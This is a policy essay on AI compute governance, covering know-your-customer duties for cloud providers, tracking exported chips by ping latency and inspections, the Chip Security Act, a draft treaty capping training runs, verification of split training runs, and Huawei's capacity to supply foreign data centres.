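*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that cloud companies check any customer whose total compute is approaching a set number of FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. The customer would have to name its directors, its ultimate owners or controllers, and anyone to whom it sublets the chips. The provider would keep these records, report customers who fit a high-risk profile and cut off any customer the government barred. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate a customer's total without looking at its code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.

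Heim and colleagues think providers could also use billing and basic technical data to distinguish a large training run from the use of a finished model. But providers can't currently confirm which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

Banks have had similar duties for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers began splitting their deposits into smaller ones. For more than ten years, regulators hardly enforced the rule. Egan and Heim report that banks filed many more reports after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but that customers also tried harder to avoid being reported.

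Splitting a run has the same effect as splitting a deposit, even if the developer has other reasons for it. In the earlier example, a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is split across three sites, each contributing 8 × 10^24. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25, each provider would see a customer at 40 per cent of it, too low to trigger even the first warning. One company that owned all three sites could add up the total. Three unrelated companies would have to compare customer lists, which might break American antitrust law. A technique called private set intersection would let any two of them find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. They would have to match the customers' ultimate owners, because one developer could appear as three subsidiaries.

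A host country that opposed customer checks could exempt its own cloud companies from them, but American providers operating there would still have to follow American law. Because customers could move to countries with laxer rules, Egan and Heim also propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set common standards.

### Tracking chips after the sale

A chip register lists where each accelerator is supposed to be, and a location check tests whether it is there. The best-known method is to send the chip a coded message from a server at a known place and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply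 from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone has copied its secret key to another machine.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a central ping system backed by physical inspections. It estimates that the cost would be feasible but not trivial, and warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It also recommends that one organisation know where every chip should be, even after several resales.

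The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips exported from the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be pings or "periodic" site audits. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can prepare.

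Random checks can be small. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing, an inspector who looks for 30 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding that at least one is missing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

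The act was close to becoming law on 5 December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the act and two other chip bills. Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days.

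Location checks alone would do little against a compute haven. A chip that a developer bought legally for a site in Paraguay passes the check if it responds from Paraguay, whatever it is being used to train. The register would at least show how large a training run the sites could host, as in the Malaysian example, but not who was using the chips. An unwilling host could refuse to admit inspectors, and the supplier could respond by stopping further sales. Most of the millions of accelerators already installed would stay outside the system, because the act covers only chips exported or transferred after the requirement begins.

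### Making chip sales depend on oversight

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using the supply of chips to give host countries a reason to regulate. An international agency would check whether a country's rules for frontier AI met a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without an approved regulatory system could not import advanced chips. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can obtain civilian nuclear technology.

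Only the few governments that control the chip supply would have to act at first. An unwilling host could keep using its existing chips for a few years, or pass the required law and not enforce it. The agency would therefore have to test whether inspectors can get records from a data centre.

Access to markets could serve the same purpose. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Member countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Similarly, if a country's aviation authority fails an American safety assessment, its airlines can't open new routes to the United States, however good their own planes are. Like the EU's rules, the proposed import ban would not affect a developer that sells nothing abroad.

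To cover split runs, the standard would have to require countries to share records with each other. Otherwise, if a run were split equally among three certified countries, regulators in each could have excellent rules and still see only a third of it.

### A treaty to limit training

The most detailed treaty proposal, and by far the strictest, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to halt progress toward AI that could defeat humanity until researchers know how to build it safely. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The agreement would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

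Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and register it. The register would list chip types, locations and, where available, serial numbers. Members would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

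The draft's definition of a cluster covers split runs. Chips count together if they are in one place, if connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if a network lets them "perform workloads together". The last test is essential because Streaming DiLoCo needs only about 1.1 gigabits a second to train a model with 100 billion parameters, which is far below the 25-gigabit threshold. The draft would also restrict research on distributed training that could let developers avoid monitored sites. That might slow improvements, but the basic methods have been public since 2023.

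The low limit makes detection harder. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. At that rate, nine such groups could finish in 90 days, using 144 chips that together cost about $4.5 million in 2025. The groups would count as one illegal cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would have to find nine small rooms, possibly in nine countries. A split run of 10^26 FLOP needs buildings that draw megawatts, which are much easier to find.

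Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out, though companies there could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If a non-member seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A host country that refused to join could therefore still train on chips it already had or could smuggle in, but it would risk attack. Scher and colleagues say governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

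### Adding up the records

| Measure | What it records | Who could add up a split run | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Customers and chip-hours at each provider | A body that receives reports from every provider | Antitrust, privacy and secrecy laws |
| Chip register | Number and location of chips | The supplier's government or an independent registrar | Who uses the chips |
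| Conditional chip sales | Quality of each country's oversight | The certifying agency | Details of individual runs |
| Training treaty | Clusters and runs above 10^22 FLOP | The treaty's technical body | Undeclared clusters |

The developer's home government could add up the compute the developer uses in each host country. As in the exchange of tax information, each host would send the home government a yearly or monthly report on large customers from its country. This would work for a Californian developer with sites in three countries. It would fail if the home government had no interest in the total, so an international body would need to receive the reports too.

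The reports could list only the developer's ultimate owner, the chip type, the chip-hours and the dates. That would be enough to estimate how much compute the developer used across all three sites. These details wouldn't show whether it had trained one large model or three smaller ones, so an agency that only added up customers' totals would regularly accuse companies of training large models they hadn't trained.

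Digital fingerprints, or hashes, could help inspectors establish whether separate sites are training the same model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice two different files don't produce the same one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store hashes of the weights they are training. In plain DiLoCo, every site starts each round with the same weights, so hashes from that moment would match, and an inspector could link the sites without seeing the model. This would help an honest developer prove its total compute, but a dishonest one could falsify the records unless the chips or trusted monitoring devices produced them.

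*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that could make such evidence trustworthy: security features inside the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Having several layers matters because a government that controls a site might defeat any one of them. Much of the technology still needed to be built or tested. The study also concerned projects with thousands of advanced chips, which is closer to the scale of runs of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP than to nine groups of 16 chips.

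Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared computation and compare the results, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Within a DiLoCo round, each site works alone, so inspectors could check its share using only its starting weights, code and data. But those are the developer's most valuable secrets, and many host countries' laws would protect them. Inspectors would probably have to run the check on a secure machine at the site and take away only a pass or fail result.

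### Stricter rules at home

Pressure for stronger rules grew during 2026. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

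Rules that can block or delay a training run would give developers a much stronger reason to leave than reporting duties do, because a company whose run is blocked could lose its place in the market, while reporting takes only some staff time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of the lead.

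A developer would gain little by moving only its data centres abroad if the law applied to its headquarters, as it seems it would under Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside labs. The law should cover runs that a company orders abroad, as California's SB 53 probably does, and runs by its foreign subsidiaries.

Companies under the rule are more likely to stay where they are and lose ground to developers it never covered. A haven would then attract new companies and investment more than it would attract existing labs. Common rules among the main AI countries would address this better than trying to stop companies from leaving, which is a good argument for the open letter's international approach.

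### Objections from host countries

Some host countries would see foreign inspections as a threat to their sovereignty. This is a strong objection to the draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives the United States and China vetoes and requires the technical body to share everything it learns with them, unfiltered. A Brazilian laboratory could need American and Chinese approval for a run that takes 16 H100s about a week. The draft offers host countries only modest protections: it limits what inspectors may remove from a site and lets a country reject individual inspectors in a challenge inspection. A reporting agreement modelled on the exchange of tax information would be much easier to accept, because local officials would collect the records and each foreign government would receive only those about its own companies.

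Poorer countries want data centres for investment and for access to AI, and may suspect that new conditions are meant to keep both in rich countries. The abandoned American tiers gave them some reason for this suspicion. But a register doesn't stop anyone from building, and under the draft treaty, members could normally buy chips while outsiders could not. However, the treaty's technical body could order countries to concentrate their chips in fewer facilities, which would tend to favour existing hubs. To attract poorer countries, an agreement should probably guarantee them some computing power.

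Safety rules can also serve commercial or national interests. In July Beijing called the three American chip bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Both complaints have some basis. The Chip Security Act is meant to keep chips out of China, and Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. A revenue threshold like California's would protect small companies. For the chip register, CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the location servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. But American officials would certify that party, so a host asked to help with AI oversight might reasonably prefer an international registrar.

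The cost of closing compute havens depends greatly on the measure. Financial institutions, which have to check millions of ordinary customers, spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. Similar checks by cloud companies should cost much less, because they would cover only the few customers who can afford an enormous training run. The United States budgeted $229 million for its financial-crime agency in 2024, less than half the estimated cost of renting the computing power for one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

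Permanent inspections would cost more, but the number of sites seems manageable. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. A treaty that covered every group of more than 16 H100s would require far more effort, and preventing training would add an economic cost.

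### Accelerators made in China

Measures based on chip supply work only if a host that will not cooperate cannot buy chips elsewhere. China is the most likely alternative supplier. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs nearly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 80 per cent as many as an H100. Huawei also sells the CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 of these chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that the system performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second, as many as roughly 300 H100s, and draws about 560 kilowatts. It needs about 2.3 times as much power as a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips to do the same amount of computing.

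A host with cheap electricity could tolerate that, but getting enough chips would be harder. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 38,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 125 to 200 CloudMatrix systems containing about 48,000 to 76,000 chips. The US government estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025, so the run would need about 24% to 38% of them, and Chinese developers wanted those chips too.

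The exports reported that year were therefore small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but the government withdrew the statement within about a day. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand of its older 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any deals. The American government had warned in May that using Ascend chips anywhere could break its export rules, because the chips may have been made with American technology.

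Production may have grown since then, but Huawei's published plans did not include a large increase in the speed of each chip. Its Ascend 950 series, scheduled for 2026, has a stated speed of about a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half that of an H100. Huawei would therefore have to make and link more chips to supply a large foreign site. American policy also affects how many chips Huawei can spare for export. Faisal reports that a bill Congress is about to attach to the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In the short run, such a ban keeps Chinese chips at home because buyers there have fewer alternatives. In the long run, it gives China more reason to build factories that could supply other countries.

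The smaller the runs that governments want to prevent, the more this weakens supply controls. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a host would need a large share of Huawei's 2025 output, and an order that large would be hard to miss. But two CloudMatrix systems could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Malaysia's 3,000 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time if each were only a third as fast as an H100. A supply agreement without China could therefore make it harder to host the largest runs in a haven for some years, but it couldn't enforce a strict limit on training. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by making China one of the draft treaty's two leading members, which would put its chip factories under the same monitoring as everyone else's.
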